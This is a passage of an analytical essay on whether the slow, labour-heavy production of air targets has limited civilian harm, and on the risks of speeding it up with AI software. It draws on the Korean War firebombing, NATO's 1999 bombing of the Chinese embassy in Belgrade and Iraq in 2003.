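# Bottlenecks as Hidden Safeguards, and What Happens When AI Removes Them

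## How air targets are produced and what a hidden safeguard is

Target production is the work of turning information about an enemy into approved targets that a force can strike. In an air campaign, it means finding a building or vehicle, identifying it, checking that an attack on it would be lawful, estimating how many civilians the attack would harm, and choosing a weapon and an aircraft for it. This work once took large staffs. In several wars they could not produce targets as fast as aircraft could hit them, so target production became the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole process.

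Armed forces have mostly treated this bottleneck as a defect to remove. Software now does much of the gathering and sorting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps in 2022 used 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. But the slow work may also have limited harm. A hidden safeguard is a stage that prevents harm although nobody designed it to and no rule protects it. Someone who removes it may never learn that it prevented harm. Air campaigns from Korea in 1950 to Iran in 2026 offer some evidence on whether target production contained such safeguards, as do government offices that replaced their clerks' reviews with automated ones.

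### From detection to strike

The American process is a convenient example because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set it out in instructions that have since become public. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), their general doctrine on targeting, uses "deliberate targeting" for targets that planners already know about and can schedule for attack, and "dynamic targeting" for those that turn up during the current day's operations. The dynamic group includes many time-sensitive targets, which a force must strike soon or lose. A fixed building normally goes through deliberate targeting, which is slower.

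Suppose an analyst studying satellite images suspects that a warehouse in a walled compound holds missiles. Any military command or intelligence agency may nominate the warehouse as a target. Specialists called "targeteers" then build an electronic folder on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) requires the folder to cover the building's location, its function, its importance to the enemy, its most important parts, the expected effect of hitting those parts, and the sources for this information. A separate reviewer at the headquarters checks the folder and returns it with comments if it falls short.

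The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, then vet the folder by voting on whether it identifies the building correctly. They may concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and they must give reasons for disagreeing. They do not vote on whether to attack. A reply normally takes ten working days, or 48 hours if the command can justify an expedited request, and a command should send only about 20 candidates at a time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute these limits to the agencies' "limited capacity to vet targets".

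The command also checks the building against its no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the regional command keeps and approves the list. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains much of the data behind it and looks for errors such as wrong coordinates or one site with two names. Schools fall in the more sensitive of the list's two categories. If the compound around the warehouse also held a clinic, staff would have to assume it still treated patients unless they could confirm otherwise. These protections depend on a current list, and the Joint Chiefs warn that delay in passing on changes raises the risk of needless harm.

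The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike would do to civilians. An analyst works through five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are any protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job? How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military gain, and does a higher commander need to make the decision? Supporting images should be no more than 90 days old, although a commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby.

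The analysis has five levels, and an easy case can stop at the lowest. According to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), analysts qualify after about 40 hours of training and two examinations with a pass mark of 80 percent. They learn the automated version of the method only after the examinations. The syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the no-strike instruction, so some details of the 2015 text may have changed.

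A military lawyer advises on whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. The commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, then decides. The warehouse formally becomes a target only after that decision. It joins the command's target list, sometimes with restrictions on how or when to strike it, and may stay there for years as part of a target bank, a stock of targets prepared in advance. Staff must recheck the images and maps in the folders for these targets every five years, or as fast as they can once a crisis begins. The commander's staff validate the target a second time before an actual attack.

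Getting an aircraft to the warehouse takes another three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the 72-hour cycle that produces each day's plan of air missions. Strategists spend 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into direction. Staff spend 24 hours choosing and ranking targets, closing the list 36 hours before the flying day. Matching targets with weapons and then allotting aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers takes about 30 hours, partly overlapping with the ranking. Writing the final order takes six hours. One of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly lose patience with this wait because it applied even to buildings that had been in the files for years.

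After the strike, analysts judge the physical damage, whether the building still works, how the weapon performed and whether to attack again. They should also assess the harm to civilians. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called this an operational imperative, but noted that the military's literature on assessment did not yet include it.

Vetting can take the longest of these steps. A command that sent the agencies one batch of 20 buildings after another, at the ordinary pace, would get through about 520 in a year, though it could ask for larger batches and faster replies. A shortage of qualified people could therefore limit how many targets are ready on a given day, even though nobody chose that shortage as a way to protect civilians.

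Most of the steps are open safeguards. Vetting was designed to catch mistakes, and legal review to prevent unlawful attacks. As Aftergood noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), the Joint Chiefs warn in bold type that carelessness at this stage can cause strategic setbacks for the United States and its allies. Commanders may skip vetting, though they are clearly advised not to. Any hidden safeguard lies in the by-products of these steps: the delay, the number of people who had to handle the folder, and the arguments they had along the way.

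### The case for friction

Kevin Baker stated the idea most sharply in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026). The title is the military's name for the steps from detecting something to striking it and assessing the result. Baker wrote the essay after American forces hit a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI, for the strike.

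Baker argues that any organisation that runs on formal procedure still needs people who interpret the rules, spot exceptions and notice when a category no longer fits the case. The organisation cannot admit that results depend on their discretion, because the procedure would then be only a suggestion, and the organisation would lose the authority it draws from seeming to follow rules. So staff use judgement while appearing only to apply the procedure, which Baker calls the "bureaucratic double bind". This judgement appears on no chart, and a manager looking for savings will easily mistake it for waste. In targeting, people exercised it in meetings, briefings and disputes between officers. Later reformers measured these as latency, or delay, but Baker holds that people used them to catch mistakes.

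The essay is partly a reply to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which makes the targeting software that American forces use. Karp admires how scouts in a bee swarm pass on what they have found without weekly reports or meetings to prepare for other meetings. Baker thinks that nobody can question a signal that passes without anyone in between.

The evidence that slower targeting is safer is mixed. Baker's best example is a study of an air operations centre in 2003, where cautious British officers slowed the pace of strikes. But Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer whom Baker cites at length, found that targets became harder to question as their folders grew thicker, because the effort already spent gave the hunt momentum. The defensible claim is that a slow process is a safeguard only if somebody in it has a reason to look again and enough standing for an objection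 to count.

Gao makes a more general version of this argument about democracy in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to a conversation with the security technologist. Gao calls friction "a pillar of democracy" because it tempers a government's more radical impulses and makes people deliberate before they decide. AI removes practical limits on people who already hold power, and Gao's main example is mass surveillance in China. Gao concedes that some friction only excludes people. Language barriers keep citizens from public debate and government services, and machine translation lowers those barriers in the European Union, which has 24 official languages. Target production has useless friction too, so it would be too broad to defend slowness in general. For example, staff who retype data from one system into another add hours and mistakes, and it is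 hard to see whom this protects.

Slow labour might have limited harm in at least three ways, and each would leave different evidence. The simplest is a cap on the number of strikes. If staff can prepare 50 targets a day, an air force with no stock of prepared targets can make at most 50 planned strikes a day. The cap works even if nobody involved has second thoughts. Without it, the number of wrong strikes should rise along with the total, but the share of strikes that are wrong need not change.

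Slow work also gives people more chances to question a target. An analyst who spends two days on a target folder may notice a playground, and a colleague at a meeting may know that the unit in the building moved out last year. If these doubts prevent mistakes, the share of wrong strikes should rise when the work speeds up, even if the total number of strikes stays the same.

Finally, when each target takes up scarce staff time, commanders must ration force by deciding which targets are worth the effort. When targets take little work to produce, commanders can attack people and places that would not have justified the effort before. They may also drift more easily into escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict. Many of these extra strikes would hit their intended targets, so a count of errors would not include them.

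Software can reduce the occasions for doubt even when every formal step stays in place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, among the risks of decision-support systems, which gather data, propose targets or rank options for a person who decides. They describe a variant in which officers check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", although the same system makes checking easier. They also expect pressure to cut staff and time further, since leaders who see one part of the work speed up may assume that judgement has sped up too. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* adds that errors need not stop such an organisation and can become an ordinary part of how it runs.

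### Reasons to expect the opposite

When commanders run out of good targets, they may keep bombing because the aircraft and crews are already in place and political leaders want results. They may hit poor targets, go back to old ones, or loosen the definition of a target. Slow production then makes the average strike worse, because a faster staff would have given them better targets.

Slow work also leaves data stale. If a folder takes weeks to build and then sits in a target bank, the building's tenants may have changed by the time it is used. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a more mundane problem, which is that headquarters keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies stop matching. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft. A shared, current database would prevent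 most of these mistakes and also be faster.

A process runs at the pace of its slowest stage, so when one bottleneck is removed, the next one sets the pace. If software raises target production from 50 a day to 500, but aircraft and munitions allow only 120 strikes a day, the force makes 120. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco foresee this for army artillery, whose units would soon run out of ammunition unless resupply sped up too. Such physical limits may protect civilians for a while after the staff limit is gone. They may not last, since the two researchers also propose similar software for planning ammunition deliveries and shortening the 72-hour air cycle.

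### Rates, counts and the length of a war

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. The error count is the number of wrong decisions, which equals the error rate multiplied by throughput, the number of targets the process completes in a given period. For example, if an air force makes 50 strikes a day and 4 percent of them hit the wrong thing, it makes 2 wrong strikes a day. At 500 strikes a day and the same error rate, it makes 20. To keep the count at 2, the rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent.

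A tenfold improvement would demand a lot of reviewers. If 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 6, 4 get through. To let through only 0.4 on average, reviewers would have to catch 96 percent of the bad nominations instead of 60, while reading ten times as many folders. Better software could achieve the same result by reducing the number of bad nominations. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, reviewers who still caught 60 percent would let through 0.4 on average. But they would have to stay just as alert while seeing bad folders far less often, which automation bias makes doubtful.

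A faster campaign may also be shorter, in which case the daily count is misleading. The error rate is 4 percent throughout the table.

| Strikes a day | Days of war | Total strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 2,000 |

If the war's aim requires striking a fixed list of 5,000 targets, the faster force makes the same 200 mistakes in a tenth of the time. If the shock of the opening days ends the war early, it makes fewer mistakes. But if staff can always find another target and the war lasts as long as it would have anyway, it makes 2,000 mistakes. The cap matters only in this last case, because the number of targets then depends on how many the force can produce rather than on the purpose of the war.

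Even when the totals are equal, a faster force has less time to learn from its mistakes. If investigators need five days to find out why a strike went wrong, the slower force makes 10 such mistakes before it can correct the cause, and the faster one makes 100.

Real error rates are hard to get, and a force that scores its own strikes may not know its own rate. In the late 1960s the US Air Force used sensors and computers to direct attacks on supply trucks in Laos, and it claimed 46,000 destroyed or damaged over the campaign. Baker recounts that the CIA found the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Strikes that hit the intended building can also kill civilians, in numbers that a commander has accepted in advance. Those deaths rise with the number of strikes even if the error rate is zero.

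For every case, we should ask what the slow stage prevented, if anything, what else changed when it was removed, and whether the error rate, the error count or both changed. The second question matters because new software often arrives at the same time as looser rules of engagement, a different enemy or a government under more pressure, and any of these could account for a rise in deaths.

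## Korea and Kosovo: what air forces did when targets ran short

An air force can run short of targets because its staff find and check them too slowly, or because its aircraft have already destroyed everything on the list. The US Air Force destroyed all the targets on its list in Korea in the autumn of 1950. NATO's staffs struggled to find and check enough targets during the Kosovo war of 1999, as Israel's did in 2006. In either situation, a commander must leave aircraft idle or find some way to add targets.

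### Korea's short list of factories

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force under General Douglas MacArthur to defend it. In July Major General Emmett O'Donnell, who had led B-29 raids on Japan in the Second World War, took command of the long-range bombers. Thompson and Nalty (1996) recount in *Within Limits*, an official Air Force history, that O'Donnell brought a list of strategic targets and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff soon supplied another. Strategic targets are the factories, refineries and depots that sustain a war, often far from the front. The second list's main targets were chemical plants at Hungnam, munitions factories in Pyongyang, an oil refinery at Wonsan and oil tanks at Rashin, near the Soviet border. The Joint Chiefs also increased the force from three groups of B-29s to five, for a total of more than 100 aircraft.

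Some of the intelligence behind the campaign was found by luck. Kim (2012), in *Limited War, Unlimited Targets*, a study based on American and North Korean records, reports that an intelligence officer came across a set of old target folders in storage on Guam. They covered 159 sites in South Korea and 53 in the North. Planners still knew some of these places well. Their order for the raids on the Hungnam explosives factory, which began on 30 July, included a diagram showing which buildings stored nitrogen, which held the dynamite lines and which housed the workers. A man who worked there later told American investigators he was surprised that the crews had so obviously avoided the housing.

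President Truman's administration required aircraft to stay away from the Chinese and Soviet borders and attack only military targets. It also refused to let O'Donnell use fire bombs on cities, as he had wanted to do at the start of the war, partly to deny North Korea a propaganda issue. O'Donnell described a plan to the US Senate on 25 June 1951 to warn the North Koreans, burn five of their major cities to the ground and destroy about 18 strategic targets. *Yet Another example of Declaration against Interest* reproduces this testimony from I. F. Stone's *The Hidden History of the Korean War*.

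These limits gave civilians less protection than Washington claimed, because most of the bombs missed. Kim cites an Air Force analysis of July 1950 that put the chance of a single bomb hitting a target 20 feet by 500 feet at 0.7 percent. A crew needed about 90 bombs for an even chance of one hit, and most of the others fell on whatever was nearby. Railway yards and factories were often in the middle of towns. The South Korean government counted 4,250 people killed by American bombing in Seoul between June and September 1950, when North Korea held the city for most of that time. This count is hard to dismiss as enemy propaganda because it came from an American ally. Kim uses such figures to dispute the historian Conrad Crane's judgement that the bombing generally limited collateral damage in the early months.

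One restriction seems to have improved the bombing by slowing it down. Because the Soviet border was less than 20 miles away, the State Department insisted that crews attack Rashin only in clear weather, when they could see the target. O'Donnell was not told. On 12 August his crews bombed by radar through thick cloud and, according to Thompson and Nalty, scattered their explosives on the outskirts of the town. After a second attempt also met cloud, Washington took Rashin off the list. Truman allowed another attack a year later, and this time the crews waited for clear skies. They dropped 300 tons of bombs, and 97 percent landed within the rail complex. Two raids are a small sample, but the weather rule was a deliberate safeguard, and its only drawback was delay.

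In mid-September Lieutenant General George Stratemeyer, commander of the Far East Air Forces, announced that his crews had destroyed practically every strategic industrial target in North Korea. They had done it in about a month of systematic bombing, without fire bombs.

### The idle bombers of October

The events of the next several weeks, taken alone, suggest that a shortage of targets restrains bombing. MacArthur's landing at Inchon on 15 September broke the North Korean army, and his troops soon crossed into the North. As the territory behind the enemy's front shrank, the B-29s ran out of suitable targets and most went on standby. MacArthur sent two of the five B-29 groups home in October. According to a United Nations (1950) press release from the start of November, the B-29s had just returned to action for the first time in five days.

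O'Donnell was describing this pause when he told the Senate, "There were no more targets in Korea." He placed the shortage just before China entered the war, but the remark is easy to misread because he had just told the senators that almost the whole peninsula lay in ruins. *The United States Air Force In Korea 1950-1953* (Futrell, 1983) gives the same timing. The heading "General O'Donnell Runs Out of Targets" appears in its chapter on the advance to the Yalu, the river along most of the border with China, before the section on the arrival of Chinese troops.

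The airmen resisted the pause. In late September Stratemeyer wanted to send more than 100 B-29s to destroy whatever remained in Pyongyang in a single attack. On 17 October he proposed attacking the border city of Sinuiju with every available aircraft. MacArthur rejected both ideas. His chief of staff had pointed out that the United Nations might soon have to rebuild what the bombers destroyed, and MacArthur hoped to capture Sinuiju intact and hand it to the government of a united Korea. The pause therefore owed much to the expectation of victory.

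### November 1950: every village a target

Chinese troops attacked South Korean units on 25 October, and on the night of 1 November they inflicted severe casualties on American and South Korean troops at Unsan. MacArthur's staff believed that about 17,000 Chinese soldiers had entered North Korea. Thompson and Nalty put the number as high as 180,000.

On 3 November Stratemeyer again asked for permission to burn Sinuiju, and MacArthur again refused. Stratemeyer then suggested the town of Kanggye, which he believed enemy troops had occupied. According to Kim, MacArthur told Stratemeyer to burn it if he wished, along with any other towns he considered of military value, "as a lesson". Two days later, as 22 B-29s set fire to Kanggye, MacArthur declared every installation, facility and village in North Korea a military target, apart from certain hydroelectric plants. Thompson and Nalty also list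 Rashin as an exception. The targets Stratemeyer gave his fighter-bombers included "all buildings capable of affording shelter".

The same order removed Sinuiju's protection, but this time someone objected. MacArthur had put the plan in a routine report hours before the bombers were due to leave, and Washington might have noticed it only after the first raid. But Stratemeyer warned the Air Force's chief of staff that stray bombs could land in China. Truman asked why the attacks had suddenly become so important. MacArthur replied that Chinese troops were pouring over the bridges and that delay could destroy his army, and Truman gave way. On 8 November, 70 B-29s dropped more than 500 tons of fire bombs on the city, and nine others tried to hit its bridges. The raid left both bridges standing and, according to photographs, destroyed about 60 percent of the city.

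Truman's question was the kind of second look that delay can make possible, but it concerned the danger to China. Nobody seems to have raised the people of Sinuiju as a reason to stop. Kim writes that Washington stood by while MacArthur abandoned the rule about military targets, but Truman's part in the Sinuiju raid suggests something closer to consent.

The order of 5 November also removed most of the work of producing targets. An analyst no longer had to show that a building held troops or supplies, because any building could shelter troops in winter. Kim describes the mission reports that one fighter-bomber squadron filed on 15 November. All seven of its flights had villages or towns as their main targets, used napalm, and attacked a village just before flying home. Commanders had got around the bottleneck by changing the definition of a target, which required no extra staff or better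 intelligence.

This also makes the error rate impossible to measure reliably, because an attack on a village with no soldiers in it counted as a mistake under the September rules and a success under the November rules. After the Sinuiju raid, the United Nations called the city a "key communications and supply center" and said crews had bombed its military targets with incendiaries. A count of wrong strikes based on such reports could have fallen while civilian deaths rose.

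### China or the shortage?

The order of events suggests that a shortage of targets was not enough on its own to set the towns on fire.

| Period | Strategic targets left | War on the ground | What the bombers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to mid-September 1950 | Many at first | UN forces retreat, then hold | Bomb industry and railways with high explosives |
| Mid-September to October 1950 | Few | UN forces advance | Stand by, and two groups go home |
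| November 1950 | Few | China attacks | Burn towns |
| April 1952 to July 1953 | Few | Stalemate and truce talks | Attack power plants, towns and dams |

The shortage had lasted about seven weeks when the policy changed, within days of the first serious defeats by Chinese troops. Kim names China's entry as the cause. The military reasons that commanders gave also fit China's entry better than the shortage. They wanted to deprive an advancing army of shelter and storage in a freezing winter, and a longer list of factories would not have met that need. The idea itself did not come from the shortage either, because O'Donnell and other senior airmen had argued for fire bombing since the first weeks of the war, when they still had plenty of factories to hit.

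The shortage of targets may still have contributed indirectly to the firebombing. Two bomber groups had gone home in October because they seemed to have nothing left to bomb. Thompson and Nalty explain that O'Donnell's command turned to fire bombs in November partly to make up for the loss of those groups, because incendiaries multiplied the damage that the remaining three could do.

### From power plants to rice fields

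The events of 1952 are a better test because China had already been in the war for about a year and a half. Truce talks had begun in July 1951, and the front was barely moving. Over several months, American aircraft had cut North Korea's railways more than 15,000 times, but repair crews kept the supplies moving.

In April 1952 two staff officers of the Far East Air Forces, Colonel Richard Randolph and Lieutenant Colonel Ben Mayo, proposed that aircraft concentrate on destruction instead. They knew that North Korea had few first-rate targets left, but they predicted, in a passage Kim quotes, that once commanders made destruction the aim, "targets can be found, developed, and successfully attacked". This is a clear statement that demand for targets can create the supply. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Bombing* describes the resulting policy, called "air pressure", as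 an effort to make the war too costly for the communists by destroying targets of high economic value.

The search soon led planners back to targets they had previously spared, including North Korea's hydroelectric plants, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. In March General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, had refused to attack the plants because they mainly served the civilian economy. General Mark Clark took over in May and approved the raids. In four days at the end of June, Navy and Air Force crews flew 1,276 sorties and destroyed about 90 percent of North Korea's electrical generating capacity.

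The target list was then short again. In July General Otto Weyland, who now commanded the Far East Air Forces, told Clark that he did not expect to find any other targets of comparable importance. He estimated that attacks on military sites had already destroyed between 40 and 90 percent of the towns and cities. He could wipe out the rest but was reluctant to, because what remained was mainly housing. Clark agreed with him.

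Yet the attacks on towns grew. The Fifth Air Force, which flew the fighters and light bombers, chose 35 towns and villages to destroy as supply centres and later raised the number to 78. At first its crews dropped leaflets telling people to leave. The State Department worried that publicity about these warnings would help enemy propaganda, and the Air Force cut back the warnings but kept bombing.

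Weyland's deputy for intelligence, Brigadier General Charles Banfill, also objected. In a long memorandum in August, he argued that the new campaign was unlikely to justify its cost because North Korea's real sources of supply were in China and the Soviet Union, out of reach. He compared the bombing to trying to starve a beggar by raiding his pantry when rich relatives up the street fed him. Brigadier General Jacob Smart, the deputy for operations, conceded that most of the remaining B-29 targets were of marginal value, but thought bombing them would still do more to end the war than another campaign against the railways. Banfill lost the argument, although he had the time, rank and information to make it.

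In March 1953 a target committee began to study the reservoirs that watered North Korea's main rice-growing areas, and Clark told Washington that breaching 20 dams could destroy an estimated 250,000 tons of rice. Weyland doubted that this was practical or desirable. His staff persuaded him to allow attacks on three dams near important railways, on the grounds that the floods would wash away the tracks. Privately, the planners regarded the railways as a cover story for attacking the rice.

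Twenty F-84 fighter-bombers struck the Toksan dam on 13 May, just after farmers had finished planting. Kim reports that the flood destroyed more than six miles of railway and 700 buildings and ruined thousands of acres of young rice. Two groups of 24 aircraft hit the Chasan dam on 15 and 16 May. The North Koreans then lowered the water behind other dams, so later attacks did less damage. NK News reports five more days of raids on two dams north of the Chongchon River in mid-June.

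According to an Air Force study quoted by Veterans For Peace, "much deliberation preceded the final order" to attack the dams and power plants. This delayed the attacks somewhat, and Weyland's doubts may have spared some of the 20 dams, though the war ended on 27 July before anyone could know. When Clark asked in June what targets were left, Weyland could think only of an all-out attack on what remained of Pyongyang. His staff drafted a request to Washington but never sent it. By the armistice, bombing had destroyed at least half of 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities.

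Other things had changed by 1952. Clark believed in force more than Ridgway did, and the deadlock in the talks made everyone in the American command impatient. Both were reasons to bomb, and the shortage of targets did not restrain commanders. It led them to attack places they had earlier thought too civilian, too residential or too marginal.

The ban on bombing China and the Soviet Union held up much better. Pilots sometimes broke it by mistake or while chasing enemy fighters, and Washington allowed attacks closer to the border as the war went on. But no president authorised a raid across the border, even when commanders complained that the most valuable targets were on the other side. The ban was clearly meant to avoid a third world war, and powerful people wanted to keep it. The towns were protected only by a rule that MacArthur could quickly set aside and, for a few weeks in October,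 by a lack of reasons to burn them.

### Kosovo: a demand for 2,000 targets

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to force Slobodan Milošević's government to withdraw its troops from Kosovo, where they were driving out the Albanian majority. Many of the alliance's leaders had expected the campaign to last only days. When Milošević held out, NATO staff had to find and prepare new targets during the war.

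They also had to satisfy the allies. NATO works by consensus, and member governments could object to particular targets or to whole classes of them. Some strikes waited for approval and others never received it. France opposed attacks on bridges in Belgrade. This open safeguard let governments stop strikes they considered unwise. It was less likely to catch a mistake about what a building was, because a minister asked to approve an attack on an arms agency decides whether such an agency should be bombed, and has to trust the file for its address.

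General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander (no relation to the Clark in Korea), instead demanded 2,000 targets. With that number to reach, staff found it easy to justify almost any site's connection to the Milošević government. Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy draws on Jon Lindsay, who served in the campaign, for this account.

Vetting that many targets at the ordinary pace under the American rules of 2016 would take almost four years. Whatever the rules were in 1999, a quota of this size gives staff a strong reason to finish each target folder and little reason to reopen one. It is also a poor guide to how much bombing a war needs, because it sets how many targets analysts must find without specifying what destroying them should achieve.

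### How a supply office became an embassy

The CIA nominated only one target during the war. It was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav government agency that dealt in military equipment. The CIA's analysts knew its street address in Belgrade but not its coordinates, which a satellite-guided bomb needs. They tried to work out the position from three outdated maps and mistakenly settled on the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the directorate.

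The embassy had moved there fairly recently. The State Department knew, but the military's database of facilities did not include the new location. A check against the database therefore showed no embassy at the coordinates, which could reassure anyone who ran it. (A stale database entry would play a similar part in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.) Further reviews also missed the mistake, because each relied on the one before. On the night of 7 May, American bombs hit the building and killed three Chinese journalists.

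Lindsay calls this failure circular reporting. Documents supporting a claim seem to confirm one another, but they all go back to the same source. In his words, they "created the illusion of multiple validations". The PowerPoint slide for the embassy looked as well checked as the slides for hundreds of targets that NATO struck without incident.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of every 100 nominated targets are wrong, and that each of three reviewers catches 60 percent of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. If all three start from the original evidence and make their mistakes independently, 4 bad targets survive the first review, 1.6 the second and 0.64 the third. If the second and third reviewers only check that the first has signed, all 4 are approved. The commander sees three signatures either way, so he may believe that about 0.7 percent of the approved targets are wrong when the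 figure is 4.3 percent, six times as high.

When reporting is circular, extra review can do harm. The two idle reviews take time and catch nothing, but they make the target look safer to strike than it is. Another review is worth the delay only if the reviewer has evidence that the previous one lacked. In Belgrade, that evidence could have come from someone who had visited the embassy or from a State Department list with its current address. A faster system that linked the State Department's records to the military's might also have caught the error, so the case supports better data at least as much as slower work.

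The official instructions already warned against treating reviews as a formality. Baker quotes the Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, which describes good analysis as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist" and instructs staff to go back and revise earlier steps. Lindsay found that practice had drifted from this guidance. The staffs he studied, in Kosovo and later in Iraq, had far more procedures for developing targets than for checking the quality of that work.

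All this assumes that the bombing was an accident. If someone chose the embassy deliberately, we can learn nothing about reviews from the case. The State Department told the Chinese government that it was an accident, in a presentation published in July 1999, but China rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Lindsay's account supports the accident explanation. He watched the campaign from inside and wrote in his journal at the time of "an immense error, perfectly packaged". But he was also an officer of the country that dropped the bombs, so his account was unlikely to persuade Beijing. Old maps, an incomplete database and an address without coordinates are at least a believable explanation for the mistake, and Lindsay found similar habits in other targeting work where nobody suspected a plot.

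Treating the embassy bombing as the only mistake among hundreds of strikes would understate the error rate, because NATO killed civilians in other strikes too. An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight, and bombing the embassy of China, a nuclear power that was not in the war, could have done more harm to the United States than dozens of misses on empty warehouses.

On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters to say that he had doubts about the target. The person who took the call asked him about collateral damage, and he could not put a concern into words. The strike went ahead. But a collateral damage estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so if the analyst was worried that this might be the wrong building, the question did not address his concern. It would have been better to ask how anyone knew that the directorate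 was there, since the evidence was a street address and three old maps.

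## Iraq and Syria, 2003 to 2017: slower and faster approval of strikes

In Iraq and Syria, the speed of review varied within each war. In 2003, British and American officers with different habits took turns running the same operations centre. Between 2015 and 2017, during the war against Islamic State, American commanders delegated strike approval to officers nearer the fighting. AI played little or no part in either case, so any difference in harm must have come from the people, rules, intelligence or places bombed.

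### The British shifts of 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. The allies ran the air war from an operations centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Air Force counted 1,966 people on the centre's staff, close to the figure that later became a benchmark for targeting software. Only about 43 percent had formal training for the work.

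Aircraft got through the prepared targets faster than planned. According to the Swedish Defence University's *The human factor in wartime targeting processes* (2022), Anna Danielsson and Kristin Ljungkvist found that staff rearranged their work to keep up the momentum and sometimes skipped assessing finished attacks because they had no time.

A team in the centre handled time-sensitive targets. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force described its work later that year in *The Evolution of Time Sensitive Targeting*. Royal Air Force officers led some shifts, under tighter rules of engagement than the Americans had. As Artificial Bureaucracy recounts, American leaders pressed ahead, while the British went back over the risks and likely benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe thought the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" had "a very positive dampening effect"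 on a sometimes chaotic pace. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

The tighter rules were an open safeguard, since the British government wanted its officers to follow them. The officers' temperament was closer to a hidden one. The officers were there because Britain had joined the invasion, and apparently nobody had sent them to slow the Americans down. They also had the authority to act on their doubts. Fyfe reports that on numerous occasions the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too quickly.

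But luck may explain much of a clean record over three weeks. If British officers led a third of the shifts and five serious incidents fell on shifts at random, the chance that all five would fall on American shifts would be about 13 percent. With ten incidents, it would be less than 2 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, and the comparison means little without a count of incidents on the American shifts, which Baker does not give.

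Nobody assigned targets to the shifts at random either. The British may have worked at quieter hours or received easier requests. Their rules may also have barred them from attacking some of the riskiest targets, which could explain their record even if the slower pace made no difference. If an American shift later took on the targets that the British had declined, the danger only moved from one shift to another. The record also leaves out the downsides of caution. A shift that approved nothing would have had no friendly fire or collateral damage, but it would have let every target escape.

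According to the Barnes & Noble listing for his study, Fyfe was a senior offensive duty officer in the same centre and drew on interviews and draft lessons as well as his own experience. He had no obvious reason to flatter the British at his own service's expense. But he was judging colleagues he knew, and his explanation based on personality is an impression. The study is decent evidence that an officer with authority can slow a hurried team without ruining its work, but only weak evidence of how many mistakes that prevents.

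Aircrews also differed in how willing they were to strike. Fyfe wrote that fighter pilots had long measured success by coming home with no bombs left. But Ljungkvist told the Swedish Defence University that some pilots in 2003 refused to attack planned targets because they thought civilians could be harmed.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

American commanders were in a particular hurry to kill Saddam Hussein and the people around him. They saw attacks on the regime as vital to its early collapse, according to *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation TELIC*, a British official history. American aircraft and missiles made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none killed its intended target.

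Human Rights Watch sent investigators to Iraq and published the results in December 2003 as *Off Target*. One investigator, Marc Garlasco, had recommended the 50 strikes as the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting and joined Human Rights Watch soon after the invasion began. He knew the process from the inside, but he was also investigating his own work. The investigators examined four of the strikes closely and counted 42 civilian deaths.

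| Strike | Intended target | Reported evidence | Civilians killed | Later fate of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | CIA informant | 1 | Captured in December |
| Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid | Informant | 17 | Captured in August |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein | Satellite phone and informant | About 18 | Captured in December |
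| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, about 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Probably a satellite phone | 6 | Captured about a week later |

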